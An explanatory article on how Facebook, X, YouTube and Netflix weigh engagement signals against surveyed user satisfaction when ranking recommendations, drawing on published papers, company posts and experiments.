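# Engagement metrics versus surveyed user satisfaction in deployed recommender systems

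## What engagement metrics and satisfaction surveys measure

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of a platform, such as posts in a Facebook feed, videos on YouTube's home page or films on Netflix. Most large platforms order items mainly by predicting how each user will act on them, for instance by clicking, commenting or continuing to watch. Companies can also survey users, usually with a short questionnaire about a post or video, but the answers do not always match the users' behaviour. YouTube, Facebook, Netflix and Twitter (now X) have each had to decide how much to rely on behaviour and survey answers.

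### How a platform ranks a feed

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, describes how Facebook ranks posts. When a user opens the app, the system collects the posts that friends, groups and pages have shared since the user's last login, along with older posts the user never saw and posts that have since started a conversation among the user's friends. It checks these posts, more than a thousand per user, for problem content, and a small, fast model cuts the pool to about 500. This leaves enough computing time for larger neural networks to estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each remaining post. The system combines these estimates into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. A last pass mixes the types of content so that the user does not get one video after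 another.

Other platforms work in much the same way. X gathers posts for its For You feed from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, predicts the user's reactions with one large model, and ranks the posts by a weighted combination of those predictions. The company published the code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

The number that orders the items is the ranking score, and it is usually a weighted sum. Meta (2023) gave this version for Instagram Explore, the tab where people look for new posts and creators:

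```
value = W_click × P(click) + W_like × P(like) − W_see_less × P(see less) + ...
```

P(click) is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will click on this item. Each W is a weight that the company chooses. The minus sign is there because a request to "see less" counts against an item. A full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms.

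Survey answers can also enter the same sum. The platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and trains a model on the answers to predict how other users would respond about other items. The predicted survey response gets its own weight in the sum, as a predicted click does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using item surveys and models of this kind.

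Suppose a feed has three candidates, and the company weights clicks at 1, likes at 2 and comments at 5. The probabilities below are invented.

| Item | P(click) | P(like) | P(comment) | Score from engagement | P("worth my time") | Score with survey term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
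| Bicycle repair guide | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The gossip story scores 0.40 + 2 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.80 and ranks first in the feed. When the company adds the predicted survey response with a weight of 1, the story falls to last place and the photo ranks first. The gossip story stays first if the weight is below 0.25, and the repair guide ranks first if the weight is above about 1.33. A company that gives surveys a small weight can therefore truthfully say that it uses them in its ranking, even if the feed hardly changes.

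### Six kinds of metric

Clicks and survey answers are two of the things a platform can measure. Cunningham and colleagues sorted the metrics in use into six groups.

| Metric | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A user's active choice to use the platform | Daily active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time |
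| Quality metric | A score for an item, the same for every viewer, with a clear good or bad end | Spam score, informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one specific item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the overall experience, or a general attitude | Satisfaction with the platform, well-being |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees later | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

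Engagement and retention are easy to confuse because both are measured from logs of behaviour. Someone who scrolls for three hours one evening and then stays away for two weeks shows a lot of engagement but little retention.

Item-level surveys have a statistical advantage over engagement data because the platform picks at random which users and items to ask about. A small fraction of users and items accounts for most clicks and comments, and people can game engagement data. The survey sample is tiny, though, so platforms need a model to estimate the missing answers. The answers also shift with the wording of the question.

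User-level surveys come closest to measuring what most people mean by satisfaction, but they are poorly suited to day-to-day decisions. Participants in the workshop agreed that most ranking changes move reported satisfaction with the platform too little for an experiment to detect reliably. For broader outcomes such as well-being or political polarization, the effects after one to six months were typically below 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). A null result may therefore mean either that the ranking change had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

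Controls let users say what they want at any time, but few people use them. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* lists a "Not Interested" option on individual posts and Tune Your Algorithm, which lets users tell Instagram what they want more or less of. Most platforms at the workshop reported that only a single-digit percentage of users use any control other than "follow". The items that users flag with negative controls also tend to do badly on quality metrics and surveys.

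### Four things "optimizing for engagement" can mean

Critics often accuse platforms of optimizing for engagement, and companies often deny it. Both can be right, because a company sets objectives at several levels, and Cunningham and colleagues separated four:

- The company goal is a total that executives watch, such as daily active users or revenue.
- Team goals usually cover six to twelve months. The company measures them against a holdout, a random group of users who do not receive the team's new features.
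- The launch test is an A/B test, in which the company assigns users at random to the old or the new version, typically for one or two weeks, and then decides whether to release the change.
- The ranking weight is the W in the formula, applied afresh each time someone opens the app.

Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, wrote in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that the platform does not aim to keep people on the app for as long as possible. This describes the company's goal, and it is compatible with a ranking score made up mostly of predicted likes and comments. Tom Cunningham, who led the workshop paper, similarly wrote in his essay *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have short-run engagement targets, while leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement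 for a small gain in retention. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more critical. It argues that when companies tie employees' performance reviews to engagement metrics, they push product design toward engagement and away from long-term value to users, whatever the company's overall goal.

The same change can also raise metrics at one level and lower them at another. Facebook once removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, mainly the penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with advertisements. After one month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (an impression is one showing of an item to one user). After two years it was less active than everyone else. A two-week launch test would have favoured dropping the penalties, and the decline appeared only in the long holdout.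 YouTube made a similar trade-off in 2012, when it accepted a short-term loss of clicks to rank partly by watch time.

### Revealed and stated preference

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what a person does, and "stated" when the person reports it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) describes engagement-based ranking as treating clicks, shares and likes as revealed preferences. Item-level surveys collect stated preferences.

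The argument for trusting behaviour is that it takes the user time or effort. Watching a ten-minute video takes far longer than ticking a box about it. Arcamona and colleagues therefore regard a choice to engage with an item as a strong sign that people get real value from it, but they concede that the same act can have different causes. A user may like a friend's post only to show that they have seen it. A like on a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony could be for the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

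Curiosity is a more troubling cause of engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random subset of them for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. If engagement reveals preference, this suggests that they wanted to see the toxic posts. A separate survey experiment suggested instead that toxicity made people curious, and that the content that held their attention did not necessarily leave them better off. The drop in time spent is consistent with both explanations, so the evidence for the curiosity explanation comes from the survey experiment.

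Default settings also make it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. According to a 2021 internal Meta document quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. If each choice revealed a preference, changing the default would have made nearly fifty times as many people prefer hidden counts.

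Surveys don't necessarily capture users' true views either. Several workshop participants had often seen answers change markedly when the survey asked whether a post would anger other people instead of whether it angered the respondent. Survey designers have long used the indirect form because people aren't fully candid about themselves. Users also don't reliably ask for more wholesome feeds. Cunningham notes that platforms have often been disappointed to learn that people feel fairly positive about content the company regards as sensitive, such as partisan speech or bad language.

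Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that as posts come closer to breaking the platform's rules, people engage with them more "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The later answer is the better guide if the user clicked on an impulse they regret, but the click is better if they enjoyed the post and are embarrassed to admit it. One click and one answer are not enough to tell these cases apart. Retention helps somewhat, because a person who opens the app again next month is not reacting to any single post, but people also return out of habit.

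### The case for ranking by engagement

Twitter used to show posts from the accounts a user followed in reverse-chronological order, with the newest first. In 2016, both Twitter and Instagram introduced ranking by predicted engagement. Instagram did so because of the volume of posts; people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from their close connections.

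Several experiments have moved random groups of users back to a roughly chronological feed, and people used the platforms less. In a 2018 test at Facebook, time spent was down by 3% after 10 days and still falling when the test ended, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A leaked report quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes what is very probably the same test, run on 0.05% of users in February 2018. People hid 50% more posts, and engagement dropped significantly. They also scrolled through the feed for longer in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements, so Facebook earned more from them. It is unclear how longer scrolling fits with less time overall; perhaps people cut back on other parts of the app. Time in the feed still rose as the feed got worse, which is a problem for using time spent as a measure of value.

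Effects were larger in a longer experiment. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a study with Meta that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Twitter ran the longest-running comparison. When it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of all users on the chronological version (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*). *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) examined a month of data from November 2021 and found that users still in the holdout saw about 38% fewer posts per day than users with the ranked timeline. After five years, this difference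 can't be merely the result of people adjusting to an unfamiliar feed.

In the most recent experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid US users of X to stay on an assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD. Among those already on the algorithm, switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch had a significant effect on self-reported well-being. The study measured engagement by questionnaire, which is weaker evidence than Twitter's own logs. The well-being result is also what one would expect if ranking changes rarely affect this kind of survey measure.

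Together, the experiments make a good case that ranked feeds hold people's attention better than chronological ones, but they do not isolate engagement prediction as the reason. Each experiment compared a chronological feed with the full production system, which at Facebook, for example, also demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Chronological users lost that protection. In the election study, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. In Twitter's holdout, the rate of mildly abusive posts was about 8% higher in chronological timelines, although people with ranked timelines saw more such posts in total because they saw so many more posts. Chronological users may therefore have spent less time partly because their feeds lacked the ranking terms for quality. The chronological feeds were also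 seldom purely chronological, since platforms typically left some content filters and diversity rules in place.

The experiments also measured only the people reading the feed. Creators have almost no reason to change what they post when a company changes the feed for 1% of its users, but they would have a strong reason if it changed the feed for everyone. The supply of posts might then get better or worse, and these tests could not detect it. Users in the two groups also influence each other, because someone with a chronological timeline still sees posts that friends found through a ranked one and shared. Huszár and colleagues, who measured the reach of political posts, expected this influence to shrink the differences between the groups, so their estimates were probably too low.

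A chronological feed is only one alternative to ranking by engagement. A platform can also keep the candidates, the models and the weighted sum, but change what the models predict.

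## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveyed satisfaction

At first, YouTube recommended the videos that attracted the most clicks. In 2012 it switched mainly to watch time, and it later began predicting how viewers would rate a video in a survey. Almost all the public evidence about these changes comes from YouTube or its parent company, Google.

### From clicks to watch time

Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that in 2008 the site had one trending page for everyone, with videos ranked by popularity. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing began with a search or a link from another site. YouTube then built personalized recommendations, and by early 2012 it was choosing them by the number of clicks each video received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting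 a television show because many people had briefly landed on it while channel surfing.

A viewer clicks before seeing any of the video, so a click mostly measures the appeal of the title and thumbnail. Goodrow gave the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, tries another video with the same result, and reaches the real footage only after several attempts. Each failed attempt adds a click, so a system that maximizes clicks gets more of them by misleading the fan than by showing the match first. Creators therefore had an incentive to make misleading thumbnails. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), the company admitted that its system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks and joked about "cleavage thumbnails".

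In March 2012, YouTube made watch time the main signal for related and recommended videos, though it still considered clicks. It later extended the change to search. According to Goodrow, views immediately fell by 20%. Some decline was to be expected even if viewers were better off, because a tennis fan who finds the right match on the first try generates one view instead of five.

YouTube also reported that total viewing time rose immediately, but gave no figure. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the company said watch time had since kept growing by 50% a year. Neither report includes a comparison group, and other factors, such as the spread of smartphones, were also increasing online viewing. Cunningham and colleagues list the change as one that raised long-term retention, but the Goodrow post they cite contains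 no retention figure.

Watch time is still a form of engagement. In 2012, YouTube said it wanted to increase the time viewers spent on the site, counting both the next video and those that followed. Some creators had shortened their videos so viewers would finish a larger share, while others had lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic would reliably work, because it was optimizing the length of the whole viewing session.

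The company justified the new target by revealed preference, arguing that more viewing was a sign that "they're happier with the content they've found". It also pointed out that more viewing would bring creators more revenue, and that YouTube had plenty of room to grow because the average household still watched several hours of television a day. The new target served the business and perhaps viewers too, so we can't tell from the switch whose interests YouTube would have favoured if they had conflicted.

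### Valued watchtime

Watch time and satisfaction can conflict when people watch for a long time and regret it. Goodrow gave the example of his own habit of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. All the time he spent on those videos would count as watch time.

YouTube responded with a metric called valued watchtime, the time people spend on videos that they consider valuable. The company asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It asks those who give one or two stars why the rating was so low, and those who give four or five what they liked, for example whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts. Someone who spends 30 minutes on a three-star video and 10 minutes on a five-star one has 40 minutes of watch time and 10 minutes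 of valued watchtime.

The cutoff makes the metric simple but discards information. Mediocre and terrible videos both count for nothing, and a minute of a good video counts as much as a minute of an outstanding one. Length also matters, so a two-hour video rated four stars contributes far more than a three-minute video rated five, even if the short one was more useful.

The wording of the survey may also affect the results. Cunningham and colleagues quote the question "What did you think of this video?" and reproduce a 2019 version that asked about a video's positive qualities, which let pleased viewers say more than disappointed ones.

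Few viewers answer the surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it receives and uses it to predict everyone else's. It checks the predictions against answers left out of the training data. Goodrow did not say how accurate the predictions were. One unnamed platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real survey answers, which means they account for only about 4% of the variation in individual answers. Such a model can still be useful for choosing among hundreds of videos, but it is a poor guide to how a particular person felt about a particular video.

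*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google, 2020) describes a further problem, response bias, in a large commercial recommender that it does not name. The recommender is probably YouTube, which fits the description better than anything else Google runs. Users answered only about 2% of the surveys they saw, and they answered more often when they were satisfied. Most of the training data therefore came from satisfied users, and the model had little data on everyone else.

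As a hypothetical example, suppose a platform sends 10,000 surveys to a channel's subscribers and 10,000 to people who found the channel by chance. Of the subscribers, 80% are satisfied and 3% answer the survey; of the chance viewers, 40% are satisfied and 1% answer. The platform receives 400 answers, 70% of them positive, although only 60% of the 20,000 viewers were satisfied.

To correct this bias, the researchers used inverse propensity weighting. They trained a second part of the model to predict the probability that a user would answer a survey, then weighted each answer by one divided by that probability. In the example, each answer from a chance viewer would count three times as much as one from a subscriber, which brings the average back to 60%. The researchers capped the largest and smallest weights, because a few answers with huge weights would make the model unstable. This made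 the correction only partial, but it still reduced prediction errors for users who were unlikely to answer, without increasing them for the others. When the team used the new predictions to rank items in a live A/B test, unsatisfying engagement fell, with the largest drop among users with low response rates.

This method can correct only for differences that appear in the model's data. If satisfied subscribers answer more often than dissatisfied subscribers who look the same in the data, the weights will not remove the bias. Testing the model on held-out answers does not solve this problem, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond. Nobody can directly check the predictions for the 98% of surveys that users ignore.

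### How YouTube combined engagement and satisfaction in one model

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, by Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019) at Google, is the most detailed public account of how YouTube ranks videos. It covers the suggestions beside a playing video. Several simpler systems first pick a few hundred candidates, such as videos on the same topic as the current one or videos that people often watch with it. A neural network then scores every candidate.

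The network predicts two groups of user behaviours at once. The engagement objectives include clicks and time spent watching. The satisfaction objectives include likes, ratings and dismissals (when a user tells YouTube to remove a suggestion). YouTube's "satisfaction" therefore covers more than survey answers, and it includes likes, which most researchers would classify as engagement.

The system combines the predictions by what the paper calls weighted multiplication. The researchers print no formula, but the usual form raises each prediction to the power of its weight:

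```
score = (prediction 1)^w1 × (prediction 2)^w2 × (prediction 3)^w3 × ...
```

A low prediction lowers a product more than it lowers a sum. In the earlier example of three posts, the gossip story had an engagement score of 0.80 and a predicted survey response of 0.20, while the friend's photo had 0.70 and 0.60. If both predictions have a weight of 1, the gossip story scores 0.16 and the photo 0.42. The gossip story still ranks above the photo if the weight on the survey prediction is below about 0.12, so the choice of weights matters as much as it does in a sum. Zhao and colleagues wrote that staff tuned the weights by hand for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction. They did not publish the weights or explain how staff weighed a gain in one against a loss in the other.

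#### Shared experts

A neural network that predicts many behaviours usually has shared lower layers that feed a separate output for each behaviour. Sharing layers saves computing time, but it can make the predictions worse when the behaviours are only weakly related, because features that help predict clicks, for example, may be useless for predicting ratings.

Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the common layers with several small networks called experts. Every prediction task has its own gate, which decides how much to draw on each expert for the video in question. For task k, the combined output is:

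```
f_k(x) = g_k1(x) × f_1(x) + g_k2(x) × f_2(x) + ... + g_kn(x) × f_n(x)
```

Here x is the network's internal description of the user, the candidate and the context, f_1 to f_n are the outputs of the n experts, and the g terms are the shares, adding up to 1, that the gate for task k assigns to them. After training, some engagement tasks used several of the same experts, while the satisfaction tasks relied heavily on a small subset. This suggests that predicting satisfaction requires somewhat different information from predicting clicks and watch time.

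The team tested the design on live YouTube traffic, measuring engagement by time spent watching recommended videos and satisfaction using survey ratings. All changes in the table are relative to a conventional shared network that needs 3.7 million multiplications per prediction.

| Model | Multiplications | Engagement | Survey satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger shared network | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
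| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

The experts account for about 1.2 percentage points of the 3.07% gain, because a conventional network enlarged to the same size gained 1.89%. Zhao and colleagues called the improvements significant but gave no margins of error.

Engagement and satisfaction rose together in every row, so better predictions can improve both. The experiment does not show what happens when the company has to choose between them. Testing that would require keeping the network the same and changing the weights, or removing the satisfaction objectives, and the researchers published no such test.

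#### Position bias

Clicks are also flawed evidence of what people want because users tend to click whatever is at the top of the list. A model trained on those clicks learns to favor the videos it placed at the top, puts similar videos there again, and collects more clicks that seem to confirm its choices.

To break this loop, Zhao and colleagues added a small side network called a shallow tower. It receives the position at which YouTube showed each video, along with the type of device, since the bias differs between phones and larger screens. During training, the system adds the side network's output to the main network's. The side network can then account for clicks caused by a video's position, while the main network learns how much users want the video itself. When YouTube ranks new candidates, it treats the position as missing.

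This correction raised the engagement metric by 0.24% in a live test. Giving the position to the main network as another input lowered the metric by 0.07%. A third method, which trained the main network to ignore position, had almost no effect (+0.01%). The researchers reported no survey results for this test, so it is unclear whether viewers were also more satisfied.

### Satisfaction as a reward

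Google later tried using predicted satisfaction at an earlier stage, when the system picks candidate videos. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), describes a recommender trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method in which the system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those followed by high rewards. The reward for a recommendation includes what the user does afterwards, with later actions counting for less, so the system can learn to recommend videos that lead to good sessions.

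The platform is again unnamed but probably YouTube. Its surveys used a scale of one to five and counted four and five as satisfied, as valued watchtime does. The researchers examined more than two million interactions for which they had survey answers. People who gave higher ratings had typically watched a larger share of the item, but people who had watched the same share often gave very different ratings, so a platform that measures only watch time will often misjudge satisfaction. The identity of the item also predicted the rating better than the time spent on it did.

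The original system's reward consisted of engagement alone. The team added a part that predicts the probability, p, that the user would call the item satisfying, and changed the reward to:

```
reward = engagement × p    if p is above 0.75
reward = 0                 otherwise
```

If the reward is measured in minutes, a 20-minute view with a 70% chance of satisfying the user falls below the cutoff and earns nothing, while a 5-minute view with a 90% chance earns 4.5. The cutoff was essential, because multiplying engagement by the chance of satisfaction without it reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfied engagement.

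They compared the new reward with the old one in an A/B test that ran for over a month:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement (predicted) | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement (predicted) | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The main results, in the first two rows, depend on a model's predictions of satisfaction. The team used a separately built model, which makes it less likely that the recommender merely learned to exploit its own predictor's errors. Both models still learned from the minority of users who answer surveys. The real survey answers, likes and dislikes are therefore an important check, and all moved in the expected direction.

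The changes are small, but this was one of several systems that supply candidates, and a separate model still decided the final order. If that model already took predicted satisfaction into account, the test measured only the added benefit of using it in this system as well. Christakopoulou and colleagues did not report the change in total engagement. If total engagement is the sum of satisfied and unsatisfying engagement, it rose as long as less than about a fifth of it was initially unsatisfying. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), a revised version of the paper, reports the same experimental results.

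### Demoting tabloid-style videos

In 2015, YouTube noticed sensationalist, tabloid-style videos appearing on people's home pages and began to rank them lower. It identified them with a classifier, so the demotion reflected YouTube's judgement of their quality rather than how each viewer would have rated them.

Goodrow described the results in a 2018 book by the investor John Doerr, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5%. Within three months, it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group whose recommendations YouTube had left unchanged. Goodrow's 2021 post did not mention the initial fall and said that watch time had increased by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no limits on such videos. The two accounts are compatible if watch time first fell by 0.5% and then ended up 0.5% higher, but it is odd that the same number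 appears with opposite signs, and YouTube has not published the data needed to check.

If the fuller account is right, a launch test of one or two weeks would probably have counted against the change. Facebook saw a similar reversal over two years in a holdout group without clickbait penalties. A short test measures how people react to the videos they are shown, but it can miss a gradual change in how often they return. It may also end before the recommender has learned what to show in place of the demoted videos. YouTube has not said which of these explains the recovery.

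This test is good evidence that short-run and long-run engagement can move in opposite directions. It doesn't show that viewers were more satisfied, because it measured watch time. It also doesn't establish that demoting low-quality videos generally makes up for the viewing it initially loses. Only a few cases are public, and companies have more reason to discuss a demotion that eventually worked out than one that kept losing them viewers.

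### When YouTube overrules its viewers

YouTube does not want to recommend every video that satisfies people. Goodrow wrote that the company would not want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even if someone reported being very satisfied with it. For news and information, human evaluators judge how authoritative videos are, and YouTube trains models to extend their judgements to the whole site. It also demotes what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules. After it began doing so in 2019, the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%.

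Goodrow also argued that surveys supported this policy, because borderline videos satisfied only a very small portion of YouTube's viewers. Audience feedback can give the opposite impression because loyal viewers tend to rate their favourite channels highly, whatever outsiders think, as Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher quoted by Fortune (2019), pointed out. The recent videos of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Most people may dislike a video that its own audience loves. A survey of people who have watched the video mainly reaches that audience, so a high average rating is weak evidence that YouTube should recommend it more widely.

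### What YouTube discloses now

In January 2022, YouTube's public page about recommendations still explained valued watchtime, including the rule that only videos rated four or five stars count. By 2026, YouTube had removed that explanation. The current version of the page, *Recommendations*, lists satisfaction surveys among the signals YouTube uses, along with viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. YouTube may still calculate valued watchtime internally, but it no longer tells the public how it defines satisfaction.

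The company has meanwhile made satisfaction a more prominent goal. In early 2026, YouTube's help page for creators said its algorithm aimed to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The page listed survey responses as one signal, along with others such as likes, shares, comments and "not interested" feedback. In an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, said the company wanted to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending" as well as what they do. He named likes, dislikes and survey responses as ways to find out. He also said YouTube had applied large language models to its recommendations, so the architecture that Zhao and colleagues described in 2019 may be out of date.

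YouTube does not say in any of these statements how much weight the surveys carry in the ranking. It says it has no set formula because the importance of each signal depends on the user. If someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate badly, YouTube gives their shares less weight. This is a sensible way to personalize recommendations, but it means a single published weight would not show how much the surveys matter. An outsider would need to see how the recommendations change when YouTube removes the survey predictions, and how satisfied users are with the result.

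Independent researchers cannot run that experiment, but they can study the controls that users see. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) included a survey of 300 adult YouTube users in the United States. Of these, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Among those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5 on average. The researchers also tested the feedback options and found that they had little effect on the suggestions beside a playing video, which is the list that Zhao and colleagues' system ranks. That system used dismissals as one measure of satisfaction, but users who don't know about the button cannot use it to show that they dislike a suggestion.

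## Netflix: trusting what people watched over how they rated it

Netflix originally based its recommendations on star ratings. It noticed that people often watched something other than what they rated highest, so it decided to rely mainly on what they watched. YouTube, by contrast, started with clicks and later added ratings.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix introduced five-star ratings in 2001, when it rented DVDs by mail, according to *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization*, from Gibson Biddle's askgib newsletter. The stars beside a film showed how much Netflix predicted the member would like it, and members could rate films they had seen. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company relied heavily on ratings because, once a disc was in the post, a rating was the main sign that anyone had watched it.

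In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its rating predictions by 10%. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, which some 480,000 users had given to 18,000 films, as Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) describe in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*. They then had to predict 2.8 million ratings that Netflix kept hidden. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an article in a Caltech magazine, explains that Netflix scored the entries by root mean squared error:

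```
RMSE = √( average of (predicted stars − actual stars)² )
```

If a member gave three films 5, 3 and 2 stars and a contestant predicted 4, 3 and 3, the error is √(2/3), or about 0.82. Every hidden rating counts equally, and films the member never rated are excluded. The error doesn't depend on which film the member would choose to watch tonight.

Netflix adopted some of the contest's algorithms, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that it still used them to predict ratings. But it never implemented the winning entry, partly because streaming had changed the task, according to the blog post *Movie recommendations and the time-shifted self*. Netflix could now see what each member played, on which device and at what time of day, and which recommendations they ignored. Amatriain also lists browsing and searches in *Big & Personal*. By 2015 the predicted star rating was one of several facts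 Netflix might show beside a title, and other algorithms chose the titles.

### From stars to thumbs

According to Variety, Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice president of product, told journalists in March 2017 that members gave documentaries five stars and silly movies three, yet watched the silly movies more often. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* quoted his example of someone who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but watches the Sandler film ten times as often. "What you do versus what you say you like are different things," Yellin said. He offered the ten-to-one ratio as an illustration and gave no measured figure.

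The next month Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, and the predicted rating with a "% Match" score. It kept using the star ratings it already had. In A/B tests on hundreds of thousands of members in 2016, thumbs had produced three times as many ratings as stars.

Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* gave another reason for the change. Many members thought the stars showed an average of other people's opinions, as on shopping sites, and that they were reviewing titles for others when they were teaching Netflix their own tastes. Netflix had added to the confusion. Biddle recalls that it sometimes stacked separate rows of stars for the expected rating, the average rating and friends' ratings.

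A clearer label might have fixed the confusion without Netflix having to abandon the five-point scale. But if people sincerely rate documentaries above the comedies they prefer to watch, as Yellin complained, explaining the stars better won't make their ratings match their viewing. The 200% increase doesn't show which problem mattered more, because Netflix changed both the number of options and what members understood them to mean.

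Three times as many ratings provide less than three times as much information when thumbs replace stars. A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit of information, so three carry at most 3 bits, compared with about 2.3 (log₂ 5) for one five-star rating. The gain is larger if the extra ratings come from members who had never rated anything. Ratings from members who used the whole star scale lose detail, because a thumbs-up does not distinguish a pleasant film from a favourite.

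Cameron Johnson, Netflix's director of product innovation, said that thumbs also matched what people played more closely than stars did, according to Quartz's *Netflix doesn’t care whether you think the film is good*. That makes thumbs more useful for predicting plays, but it doesn't show that they measure satisfaction better. If ratings always agreed with viewing, Netflix would learn nothing from them that it couldn't learn from viewing alone.

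### What a star rating expresses

Quartz's article gives two explanations for the gap. One is that members rated films as critics would, by how good they were, when Netflix wanted to know whether members had enjoyed them. A viewer can admire a documentary about a war without enjoying it. If this explanation is right, Netflix lost little by dropping star ratings.

The other explanation is that members gave high ratings to titles they aspired to watch, so five stars reflected how they wanted to spend their evenings or what they would later be glad to have watched. If so, a service that relies only on what members play discards its best evidence of what they wanted for themselves. The recommendations that Johnson blamed on such ratings were bad only if the aim was to predict what members would watch that night.

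The ratings and the plays may not conflict. As a reader pointed out in a comment on Variety's article, three stars on Netflix's scale meant "liked it" and five meant "loved it", so members who gave a comedy three stars had said that they liked it. The same reader repeatedly left light television running in the background, but watched something good only once and with full attention. Another reader watched three-star shows because Netflix had too few five-star ones. The number of plays depends on the catalogue and on how often people are in the mood for a title, as well as on how much they enjoy each viewing. Someone who loved a harrowing documentary may not want to watch another the next evening.

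A few tests could tell the explanations apart:

| Test | If members rated as critics | If members rated by what they wanted to have watched |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a random sample of viewers how good a title was and, separately, how glad they are that they watched it | Documentaries lead only on the question about quality | Documentaries lead on both |
| Let members choose one title for tonight and one for next week | They choose comedies for both | They choose a comedy for tonight and a documentary for next week |
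| Give predicted stars extra weight on some members' home pages | These members are no more satisfied | These members are more satisfied or keep subscribing longer, even if they watch less |

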